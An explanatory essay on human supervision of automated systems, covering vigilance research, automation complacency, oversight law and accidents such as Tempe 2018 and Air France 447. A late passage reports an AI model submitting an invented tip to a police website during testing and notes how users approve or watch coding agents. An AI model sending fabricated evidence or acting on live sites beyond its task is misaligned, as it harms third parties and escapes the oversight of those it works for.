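The calculation changes if someone has to be on duty around the clock in case of a fault. Staffing one post for all 8,760 hours of the year costs £438,000, whether or not anything goes wrong, so the same system would pay for itself in under a year. Cost is therefore a good reason to keep people for scheduled work, or for rare faults if they have other work in the meantime, but a weak reason to employ someone only to wait for a fault.

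Comparisons between the cost of people and the cost of machines tend to leave out expenses on both sides. Bainbridge pointed out that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely get to practise. Cummings complained in 2018 that businesses were ignoring the cost of maintaining and repairing robots.

Employing people can also be cheaper than designing a system well. Crootof and colleagues note that it is sometimes easier to employ someone to enter information into a system and explain its jargon to customers than to build an interface customers can use themselves.

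### What the public will accept

Bainbridge also expected people to remain because "the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". She gave no evidence for this, and it has proved only partly true. People ride in driverless metros and robotaxis, though many would probably refuse to board an airliner without pilots.

Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman, whose research Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. But people cared far more about whether the data had been collected for that decision or compiled by a third party than about who or what made the decision. An organisation that wants public trust might do better to change the source of its data than to add a person.

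Public acceptance is also a weak safeguard, because a supervisor who can do nothing may still reassure people. Crootof and colleagues call this a "stand-in" role, in which the person's presence shows that someone has acted on the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop serve this purpose. Passengers who trust such a person to save them are mistaken.

A better argument is based on dignity. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to pass sentence, even if an algorithm could predict reoffending more accurately, because a judge can listen and give reasons. Passengers may stop worrying about driverless trains after a few safe journeys, but a good record would not answer the defendant's objection. France bans automated decision-making in its courts.

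### Someone who can answer for the outcome

Bradshaw and colleagues argue that people must be the problem holders because society holds only people responsible for consequences. A court cannot punish an autopilot. But a person can be held responsible for an outcome without having the authority to influence it.

Crootof and colleagues suggest that people can legitimately answer for a decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. Some supervisors lack one or more of these but still take the blame, which leaves a gap between their responsibility and their authority.

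*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the operator nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver, blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation and can shield the people who designed and managed it. Elish expected this to happen with self-driving cars too, and noted that within days of the 2018 Tempe crash the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that its safety driver might face charges.

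Flight 447 shows how rules can contribute to this. After the sensors froze, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and failed to recover. All 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Further down, they mentioned that Airbus had known about icing in these sensors and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

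Elish traces some of the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. Under US standards, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. A separate regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft. If the way control passes between the two causes an accident, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

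The US Navy responded similarly to a 2017 collision in which the destroyer USS John McCain hit another ship and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, the destroyer's touch-screen steering system had let helmsmen transfer control between stations without realising it, and the indicator showing which station was steering was too small for them to notice. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

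An operator in a moral crumple zone may be partly at fault. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, which made the accident much worse. They misread the situation partly because the control room had no direct indicator for the water level in a critical tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which remained full. Elish objects that the public blamed them out of proportion to the control they had.

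Elish chose famous accidents, so her cases cannot show how common this is. She also describes an exception, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. Both the lawsuits and the press blamed the machine rather than its operators. Investigators had spent months tracing the fault before the public heard about it. Blame can also shift after an investigation. Pilots took the blame for two Boeing 737 Max crashes until investigators found a flaw in the flight-control system. Boeing later agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a fraud charge.

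There are still good reasons to name a supervisor. A doctor who has to sign for a treatment has a reason to check it, and an injured patient has someone to ask for an explanation and a place to start a claim. Without a named supervisor, the hospital and the software company can each refer the complaint to the other. But the threat of blame can deter only someone who can act differently. It works well on a doctor who can spend ten minutes with the patient and refuse the computer's advice, and does little when a pilot has seconds to understand a failure. In the pilot's case, liability would do more good if it also reached the manufacturer, which can change the design. A court can hold both the pilot and the manufacturer liable.

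### A legal duty

Legislators usually require a supervisor for one of the other reasons, but once they have done so, an organisation must appoint one whether or not it agrees. The European Union's AI Act does this for high-risk systems, which include software for selecting job applicants and safety components in some regulated products. Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

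- understand its relevant abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or bring it to a safe stop.

Overseers who know about automation bias may still fall into it. A provider might meet this requirement with an on-screen warning that doesn't make people check more often.

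Crootof and colleagues criticised the Act's 2021 draft because it made nobody responsible for the person and the machine as a combined system. Providers had to build in the means of oversight, but the organisations using the system only had to follow the instructions. Those organisations did not have to train overseers, prevent fatigue or give overseers any authority. US railway regulations are much more specific, and require designers of some train-control systems to account for operators' limited memory and capacity to process information.

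The final Act, adopted in 2024, partly addresses the criticism. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but sets no limit on how many cases one person may review in an hour.

None of this has been properly tested yet, because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

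Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects more generally to mandates of this kind. He surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The first is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies expect. The second, which follows from it, is that the policies make faulty algorithms look legitimate, and vendors and government agencies can avoid accountability while frontline staff take the blame. In a 2025 comment to the Financial Times, summarised in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he added that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

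Green proposes that institutions do more of the overseeing. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could use the algorithm only if the public approved.

A case in Michigan gives each side some support. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS, which accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent when a person reviewed the case. The two groups of cases may have differed, so human review may not account for the whole gap, but the reviewers probably prevented many false accusations, though they also let many through. After a lawsuit, the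 state agreed to involve a person in every fraud decision. Green's procedure might have stopped the agency from using the system at all, but only if whoever reviewed the justification had spotted the problem.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reaches a conclusion close to Green's. It argues that UK and EU law focuses on certain arrangements that may not achieve their aims, and that failures are often outside the person's control. But it recommends that the law recognise which arrangements work and assign responsibility accordingly, instead of scapegoating the human.

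People are also kept in the loop for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for them. The person may correct the machine's mistakes, act as a backstop when it fails, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. They may also slow the system down, help people use it, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or serve as the stand-in described earlier. For example, a regulator could require a person to approve every high-frequency trade because the delay would slow the market.

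Crootof and colleagues say lawmakers should state which role the human supervisor is meant to play and then regulate the whole system, including training, workload and design. Their models are US rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where expert agencies regulate closely and failures cause visible injuries. This approach is harder to apply in a welfare office, and they accept that regulation this detailed may not be worth the effort outside such fields. Lawmakers may also leave the role vague on purpose, because they can agree to require a person without agreeing on why.

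### Five jobs in one hospital

A hospital might use software that reads patients' records and alerts a doctor when it calculates a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. How the doctor should respond depends on why the hospital wants a doctor involved.

| Reason | Doctor's job | Powers needed | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen events | Examine patients and notice what the software could not know | Overrule alerts and treat patients the software missed | Fewer deaths and wrong treatments than with the software alone |
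| Cost | Assess the few patients whose records the software cannot read | Decide those cases | Lower cost than extending the software, with equal safety |
| Public acceptance | Explain decisions to patients and families | See the reasons for an alert | Patients accept the system, knowing what the doctor really does |
| Answerability | Sign for the treatment | Enough time, information and freedom to refuse | An injured patient gets an explanation and redress from someone who could have acted differently |
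| Law | Oversee the software as Article 14 requires | Understand, disregard and stop it | An inspector finds that the hospital and the provider have met their duties |

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The software flags 45 of them but also flags 190 of the other 950, making 235 alerts. If a doctor spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing them all takes about 39 hours. If the hospital allows one minute each, it takes just under four hours.

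In that minute, the doctor cannot examine the patient properly, so most of the software's mistakes will go through. These include the five patients it missed, because there was no alert for the doctor to review. The doctor can still perhaps reassure a relative and sign a form, which might satisfy an inspector who looks only at the paperwork. The signature also makes the doctor answerable for decisions they had no time to make.

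More time would help only if the doctor felt free to disagree. Many US states require doctors to consult an algorithm before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The company behind the risk score says it does not replace a doctor's diagnosis. But Crootof and colleagues point out that doctors who overrule it risk prosecution for overprescribing, which gives them a reason to follow the score even when they think it is wrong, for example when it flags a cancer patient as someone who goes from doctor to doctor for drugs. If the hospital wants its doctors to correct the sepsis software, it will have to protect those who overrule it in good faith, including those who turn out to be wrong.

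## Watching a machine that is usually right

A supervisor with plenty of time and full authority can still fail to notice that a machine has gone wrong. Attention fades when little happens, and trust grows the longer the machine runs without trouble. If the machine is better at the decision than the person, the person may also be unable to tell a good decision from a bad one, however closely they look.

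### Mackworth's clock

In the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in *Workload Transition*, describes how the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

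Mackworth gave people a task even duller than watching radar. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step a second. In 20 minutes, it skipped a step in 12 of about 1,200 movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break.

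Accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. People who took a break recovered completely. In another version, participants also waited for a telephone call encouraging them to try harder, which came after an hour. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, attributes the improvement to the interruption rather than the encouragement, because urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

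The decline in detection is only part of the problem. The review reproduces results from three early laboratories. Over the session, detections fell from about 85 per cent to 75 per cent in one, and from around 70 per cent to just above 50 in the other two. The watchers were therefore missing between 15 and 33 per cent of the signals at the start, before they had time to get bored.

Relying on Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that it is "impossible" for even a highly motivated person to maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That is a little strong, since the people studied still caught half the signals after two hours, but it is fair for a plant where missing one fault in three would be a disaster.

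Researchers still disagree about what fades. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a signal from a non-signal from how willing they are to report one. Suppose each movement of the pointer leaves an impression of some strength. Ordinary steps leave impressions scattered around zero, and skips leave impressions scattered around a higher value, *d′*, measured in standard deviations. The watcher reports a skip whenever the impression exceeds a threshold, *c*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

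- the detection rate is Φ(*d′* − *c*);
- the false-alarm rate is Φ(−*c*).

Someone who detects 80 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of non-signals has a *d′* of about 2.9 and a threshold, *c*, of about 2.05. Their detections can fall because *d′* shrinks, meaning they are worse at telling signals from non-signals, or because *c* rises, meaning they want stronger evidence before reporting a signal. If *c* rises, their false alarms fall too.

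*Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that the threshold is often what changes, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity seems to drop only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals or a rapid stream of events. The 2025 review casts some doubt even on that, noting that people on a long watch may stop attending for a while because they are daydreaming or looking elsewhere. They then report nothing, which in the data looks like a mixture of a changed threshold and lower sensitivity.

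These explanations call for different remedies. A supervisor who has become too reluctant to report needs to know that false alarms are welcome, while one who has stopped looking needs a break or a second person watching.

A control room also gives people more to watch than a single clock face. In some experiments, people monitored six to 36 sources of signals for several hours and their performance hardly declined, though they still missed many signals. In another, people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. Nobody has fully explained the difference.

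Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for rare faults. But then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails, which happens even more rarely. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy out numbers without noticing what they are.

### Trust and complacency

Mackworth's participants had to detect the signals themselves, whereas a supervisor usually monitors a machine that does the detecting, and the machine's record affects how closely the supervisor watches. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any that the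 routine missed.

For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 per cent or 56.25 per cent. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the changeable routine caught about four in five of the malfunctions it missed, while people with the constant routine caught only about a third.

Some people in the constant condition supervised a routine that missed nearly half of all malfunctions, so a supervisor can grow less watchful even when the machine performs poorly. It may be enough that the machine's performance stays the same.

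When monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference. People with other work to do had evidently been giving the gauges less attention. This result can be reconciled with Mackworth's because his signal was a single, momentary skipped step, and people miss brief signals more often than ones that stay visible for a few seconds.

The kind of mistake people make has changed similarly in aviation. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force officer's review of the research (Olson, 2000), reports that automation reduced pilots' wrong control actions but increased their failures to act when they should have.

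Parasuraman and colleagues presented their result as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the real fault may be in the design. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article for safety investigators, quotes their objection.

To judge whether a supervisor checked a machine too seldom, we need to know how often they should have checked. Suppose the machine fails *λ* times an hour, and each failure lasts until somebody notices it. Let *k* be the loss from work neglected during each check, and *m* the loss from each hour of unnoticed failure. Someone who checks every *T* hours finds a failure after *T*/2 hours on average, so the total loss per hour is *k*/*T* + *λmT*/2. This is lowest when *T* = √(2*k*/*λm*). If an improved machine fails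 a hundred times less often, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. A supervisor who checks less often after a long good run may therefore be right to do so, and is complacent only if they wait longer between checks than the best interval.

The right amount of checking depends on the details of the task. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best pattern of looking for a flight simulation with one automated task, and found that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. In earlier data, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had used a less efficient pattern than the model's best one. Complacency seems an unlikely explanation, because they became more efficient over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse.

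The formula also assumes that a failure lasts until someone notices it. This is reasonable for a slow leak in a chemical plant. But on a road, a hazard can appear and lead to a collision in five seconds, so a driver who glances up every ten seconds can miss the hazard entirely.

### A decision the person could not have made

Bainbridge's most serious objection to monitoring applies even to a supervisor who never gets bored. If a company can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more information and more precise criteria. The person therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge more generally whether its decisions look "acceptable".

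A company may have installed a computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job. In that case, a supervisor who disagrees with the computer has no good reason to prefer their own answer. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

A plant's controls can also hide a fault from the person watching. If a pipe begins to leak, an automatic valve may open further to keep the pressure steady. The pressure gauge looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be out of control. Bainbridge recommended that machines fail obviously and monitor their own corrections for unusual changes.

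She saw that if an operator has to check the computer by following its reasoning, it must use methods and a pace that a person can keep up with, even if others would work better. Checking also takes effort. She cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's answers as well.

The argument is strong but has limits, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A driver who could never calculate the fastest route across a city can still see that the road ahead is closed. To catch a bad decision, a person needs information that the computer lacks or has misread, and the decision has to look bad before it does harm. Someone who sees only the computer's display has no such information and no early sign that a decision is bad.

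People who do a task themselves get more of this information. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, cites an experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel in which people noticed failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one. But Bainbridge notes that manual operators notice changes in the readings they need for their task, and may be as bad as anyone else at noticing changes in the rest.

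### One wrong decision in a thousand

Even a good supervisor of a very reliable machine will usually be wrong when they step in. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 decisions and one of them is wrong. Its supervisor spots 80 per cent of wrong decisions and mistakenly objects to 2 per cent of right ones, which is far better than most people did in experiments in Mackworth's tradition. On average, the supervisor will make 0.8 correct interventions and about 20 mistaken ones (2 per cent of 999), so only about 4 per cent of the interventions will be right.

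The result depends heavily on how often the machine errs and how cautious the supervisor is:

| Wrong decisions per 1,000 | Supervisor detects | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Mistaken interventions | Interventions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 2% | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 0.8 | 20 | 4% |
| 1 | 42% | 0.1% | 0.4 | 1 | 30% |

The supervisor is the same in the first two rows, but the machine has improved, and this alone changes the supervisor's objections from usually right to nearly always wrong. In the third row, the supervisor can tell errors from correct actions as well as before (*d′* is still 2.9) but has raised their threshold for intervening. They now make one mistaken intervention instead of 20, but miss more than half of the machine's errors.

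Some of what looks like complacency in real supervisors may be sensible. If nearly every objection turns out to be a mistake, and especially if each one brings a complaint from colleagues, a reasonable person learns to object less.

The harm from mistaken interventions depends on what an intervention does. If it only pauses the machine for a second look, the supervisor causes 25 needless pauses for every error they catch. Those pauses are worthwhile if the error would kill someone, but they are a nuisance if it would misfile an invoice.

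Intervening can increase the number of errors if the supervisor's own decision replaces the machine's. Suppose the supervisor's decisions are right 90 per cent of the time. For every thousand decisions the machine makes, the supervisor then corrects an average of 0.72 errors but spoils two good decisions, so the total rises from one error to about 2.3. To avoid adding errors, the supervisor would have to be right about 96 per cent of the time when they intervene. These may well be the hardest cases, and a supervisor who rarely practises the task is less likely to get them right.

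The arithmetic supports giving supervisors an easy way to stop the machine before they have to overrule it. It only weakly supports removing the supervisors, because the result changes completely if the machine is wrong more often than its owners believe.

### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US transport safety investigators, reconstructs the final seconds from the car's own data:

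- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- **5.2 to 2.7 seconds:** it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other".
- **2.6 seconds:** it settled on a bicycle, and then predicted that she would travel along the next lane.
- **1.5 seconds:** it classified her as "other" again, now partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her.
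- **1.2 seconds:** it recognised that a collision was imminent, and held back its braking for one second.
- **0.2 seconds:** it sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.
- **0.02 seconds:** the operator took the wheel. The car was doing 39 mph.

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

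Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the operator got no alert when it began. If full automated braking could not prevent a crash, the software would not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

The operator was looking down. She had put her phone near the bottom of the centre console, where, according to records, it streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking towards the console, including 23 glances in roughly the last three minutes. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet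 had recorded no input from her.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to see the woman and start to respond in time. Any ordinary driver who was watching the road could have recognised the danger, so the supervisor did not face one of the impossible decisions Bainbridge described.

Until the autumn before the crash, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and another to note unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person, with a tablet to simplify the note-taking, so that it could put more cars on the road. This also removed a witness, and it is hard to imagine anyone streaming a television show for 39 minutes next to a colleague whose job was to record what the car was doing.

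The software also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both companies thought the two systems would interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, its standard braking avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have avoided her less often.

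A camera filmed the operator throughout, but Uber seldom looked at such recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers who checked recordings identified 18 operators who had used their phones, and dismissed nine of them. This operator had a clean record and had recently received a performance award.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency". It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. "Complacency" is a poor fit for someone who watched television against company rules. But she had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, usually without trouble, and the experiments suggest that even operators who followed the rules would have been watching less carefully by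 then.

In 2019 prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. But the operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation. Uber put a second person back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's braking switched on.

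### The Patriot crews

Fifteen years earlier, the crews of Patriot missile batteries in Iraq and Kuwait were paying attention but had little to check the computer against. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army study of air defence, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) report that Patriot batteries successfully engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring. They also report "an unacceptable number" of attacks on friendly forces, which they attribute to the system misclassifying what its radar had found. One battery shot down a British Tornado, and ten days later another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

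The woman in Tempe was visible through the windscreen, but a Patriot operator saw a symbol that the computer had already labelled as a missile, and had very little time to check the label. A Defense Science Board task force found in 2005 that the crews had been trained to trust the software. That training makes sense under heavy missile attack, when hesitation could lead to many deaths, but it defeats the purpose of having a person there to catch a mistaken label.

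Base rates made matters worse, because there were many friendly aircraft in the sky and few missiles. To take invented numbers, suppose a battery tracks 10,000 friendly flights and ten missiles. If it correctly labels all the missiles and mislabels only one friendly flight in a thousand, half of the "missiles" on its screen will be friendly aircraft. An operator who knew only that the system correctly labelled 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft would trust its missile labels far too much.

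Hawley and colleagues complained that the army did not properly understand what a supervisor's job involves or how to train someone for it. They did not conclude that crews should go back to firing by hand, because modern threats arrive too quickly for that.

### Approving what an agent does

Millions of people do a version of this job when they use software agents. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask its user for permission before each command or file change. In *Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93 per cent of these requests.

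This figure alone is weak evidence that people click without reading, though it is often taken as proof. If 93 per cent of the requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user would approve 93 per cent of them. To measure complacency, a researcher would need to know how many of the approved actions the user would have refused after a proper look.

In another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), new users let the agent run without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

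If they had stopped paying attention, they would have interrupted less. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on it, letting routine actions through and stepping in when something looks wrong. That may be a better use of their attention than answering hundreds of prompts. But it depends on their noticing when to step in, and a count of interruptions doesn't measure whether they do. Noticing becomes harder when one person watches several agents at once.

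Sometimes nobody notices a machine's error for a long time. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed the case in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other actions its models took on real websites during tests and internal work. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*'s *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026).

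The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. But anyone reading it before it was sent could have seen, without special expertise, that an AI system should not be sending invented evidence to the police. As in Tempe, the error was easy to recognise, but nobody was looking. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which limits what an agent can do unwatched without requiring anyone to watch more closely.

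### Whether the pair beats its better half

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether people and AI systems perform better together than either does alone. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that involved making decisions and better on tasks that involved creating something.

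The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Adding the AI helped when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than leaving it alone. We would expect this from the base-rate arithmetic, since a weaker judge who overrules a stronger one will spoil more decisions than they fix.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they provide limited evidence of how well people would perform with today's systems. If anything, better AI has increased the number of tasks in which adding a person makes the results worse. Later medical trials have had mixed results. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who used the model handled written cases better than doctors who used conventional references, but not measurably better than the model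 alone.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which published its detection results in 2025, used AI to divide up the work of breast-cancer screening. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups of roughly equal size. In one group, software scored the mammograms for risk, then sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the other, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. The trial did not test the software alone, so it can't show that the radiologists improved on it. But radiologists no longer had to double-read thousands of scans that were almost certainly clear, and second readers saw the scans where they were most likely to find something.

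## Taking over when the machine fails

When the machine fails, the supervisor has to take control of a process that is already going wrong. They must notice the problem, work out the state of the process, decide what to do, act, and keep correcting until the process is stable. People tend to do all of this worse after a period of automatic control than if they had been in control throughout, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley divides it into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble understanding what state it is in. Bainbridge also worried that operators would gradually lose skills they no longer used.

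### What a manual operator already knows

An automatic controller can hide a fault that an operator would notice when controlling the process by hand. Suppose the cooling valve on a chemical reactor is normally 40 per cent open, but a growing blockage means it has to open by another two percentage points every hour. Anyone adjusting the valve by hand would realise within a few hours that it had to be opened further than usual. If a controller adjusts it, the supervisor may get no warning for 30 hours, until the valve is fully open.

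In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings nearly level by steering harder and harder against the imbalance as the aircraft slowed. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled over and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew recovered. A pilot flying by hand would have been holding the control wheel well over to one side and would have known how much correction the aircraft needed.

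A fault can also stay hidden when the automation is not compensating for it. In 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite-navigation aerial had come loose some 34 hours earlier, and the equipment had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The autopilot followed those estimates accurately. *On Your Watch*, a study of the grounding, argues that automation delays both the consequences of an error and the chance to detect it.

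After noticing a problem, the supervisor has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge points out that manual operators remember the predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings. For example, an operator might remember that the temperature will dip in ten minutes because a cold batch has just gone in, so the valve can stay where it is. This knowledge takes time to build up, so operators who were about to take over a manually controlled plant would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm has to either act without this knowledge or let the fault develop while they catch up.

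To decide what to do, the supervisor also needs to know how the process behaves in general. People gain this knowledge by trying things and seeing the results, and they find it harder to recall if they rarely use it. Bainbridge compares unused knowledge of this kind to a school subject you passed an exam in and have not thought about since.

Acting takes physical skill, and Bainbridge thought operators were especially likely to lose their sense of how much to correct and when. Suppose the reactor is 10 degrees too hot, and each time the operator corrects by *g* times the error, leaving 1 − *g* times the error. An experienced operator with a *g* of 0.9 brings the error down to 1 degree and then to 0.1. Someone who overcorrects, with a *g* of 1.8, makes the reactor 8 degrees too cold, then 6.4 too hot, then about 5 too cold. If *g* is above 2, each swing is bigger than the last.

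An operator whose corrections make the process swing may not be able to tell those swings from the effects of the fault. Undoing the mistakes adds to the work, and the faulty process may need unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over should be more skilled and less busy than average, whereas automation tends to reduce their skill and the failure adds to their workload.

### Hands on the wheel

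Research on cars shows that stabilising a vehicle can take longer than taking control of it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment.

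These figures measure how soon a driver starts to steer or brake, not how well they do it. In *Transition to manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study, Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. At 70 mph, a car travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds but more than a kilometre in 35. Ten seconds' warning may therefore give most drivers enough time to take hold of the wheel, but not enough to drive as well as if they had been driving all along.

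The average is also a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because about half the drivers may be slower. And drivers in a simulator know the researchers are likely to test them.

### Air France 447

Air France Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet at night, with the captain on a rest break and two co-pilots at the controls, when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The pilots' failed takeover lasted four minutes and 23 seconds and ended in a crash. The BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructed it from the flight recorders, which searchers recovered from the Atlantic almost two years later.

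| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | An alarm sounded. The co-pilot in the right seat took control, and soon pulled the nose up. |
| 11 | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. |
| 13–20 | He read out warning messages in no clear order, then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to descend. |
| 31 | The left-hand airspeed display recovered. The aircraft had slowed by about 50 knots. |
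| 46 | The stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot flying applied full power and kept pulling the nose up. |
| 97 | The captain returned. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 263 | The recording ended. |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it or the stall.

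The crew easily noticed that the autopilot had disconnected, but they did not know why. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed but did not display this to the pilots. The screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have made the pilot flying more worried about going too fast.

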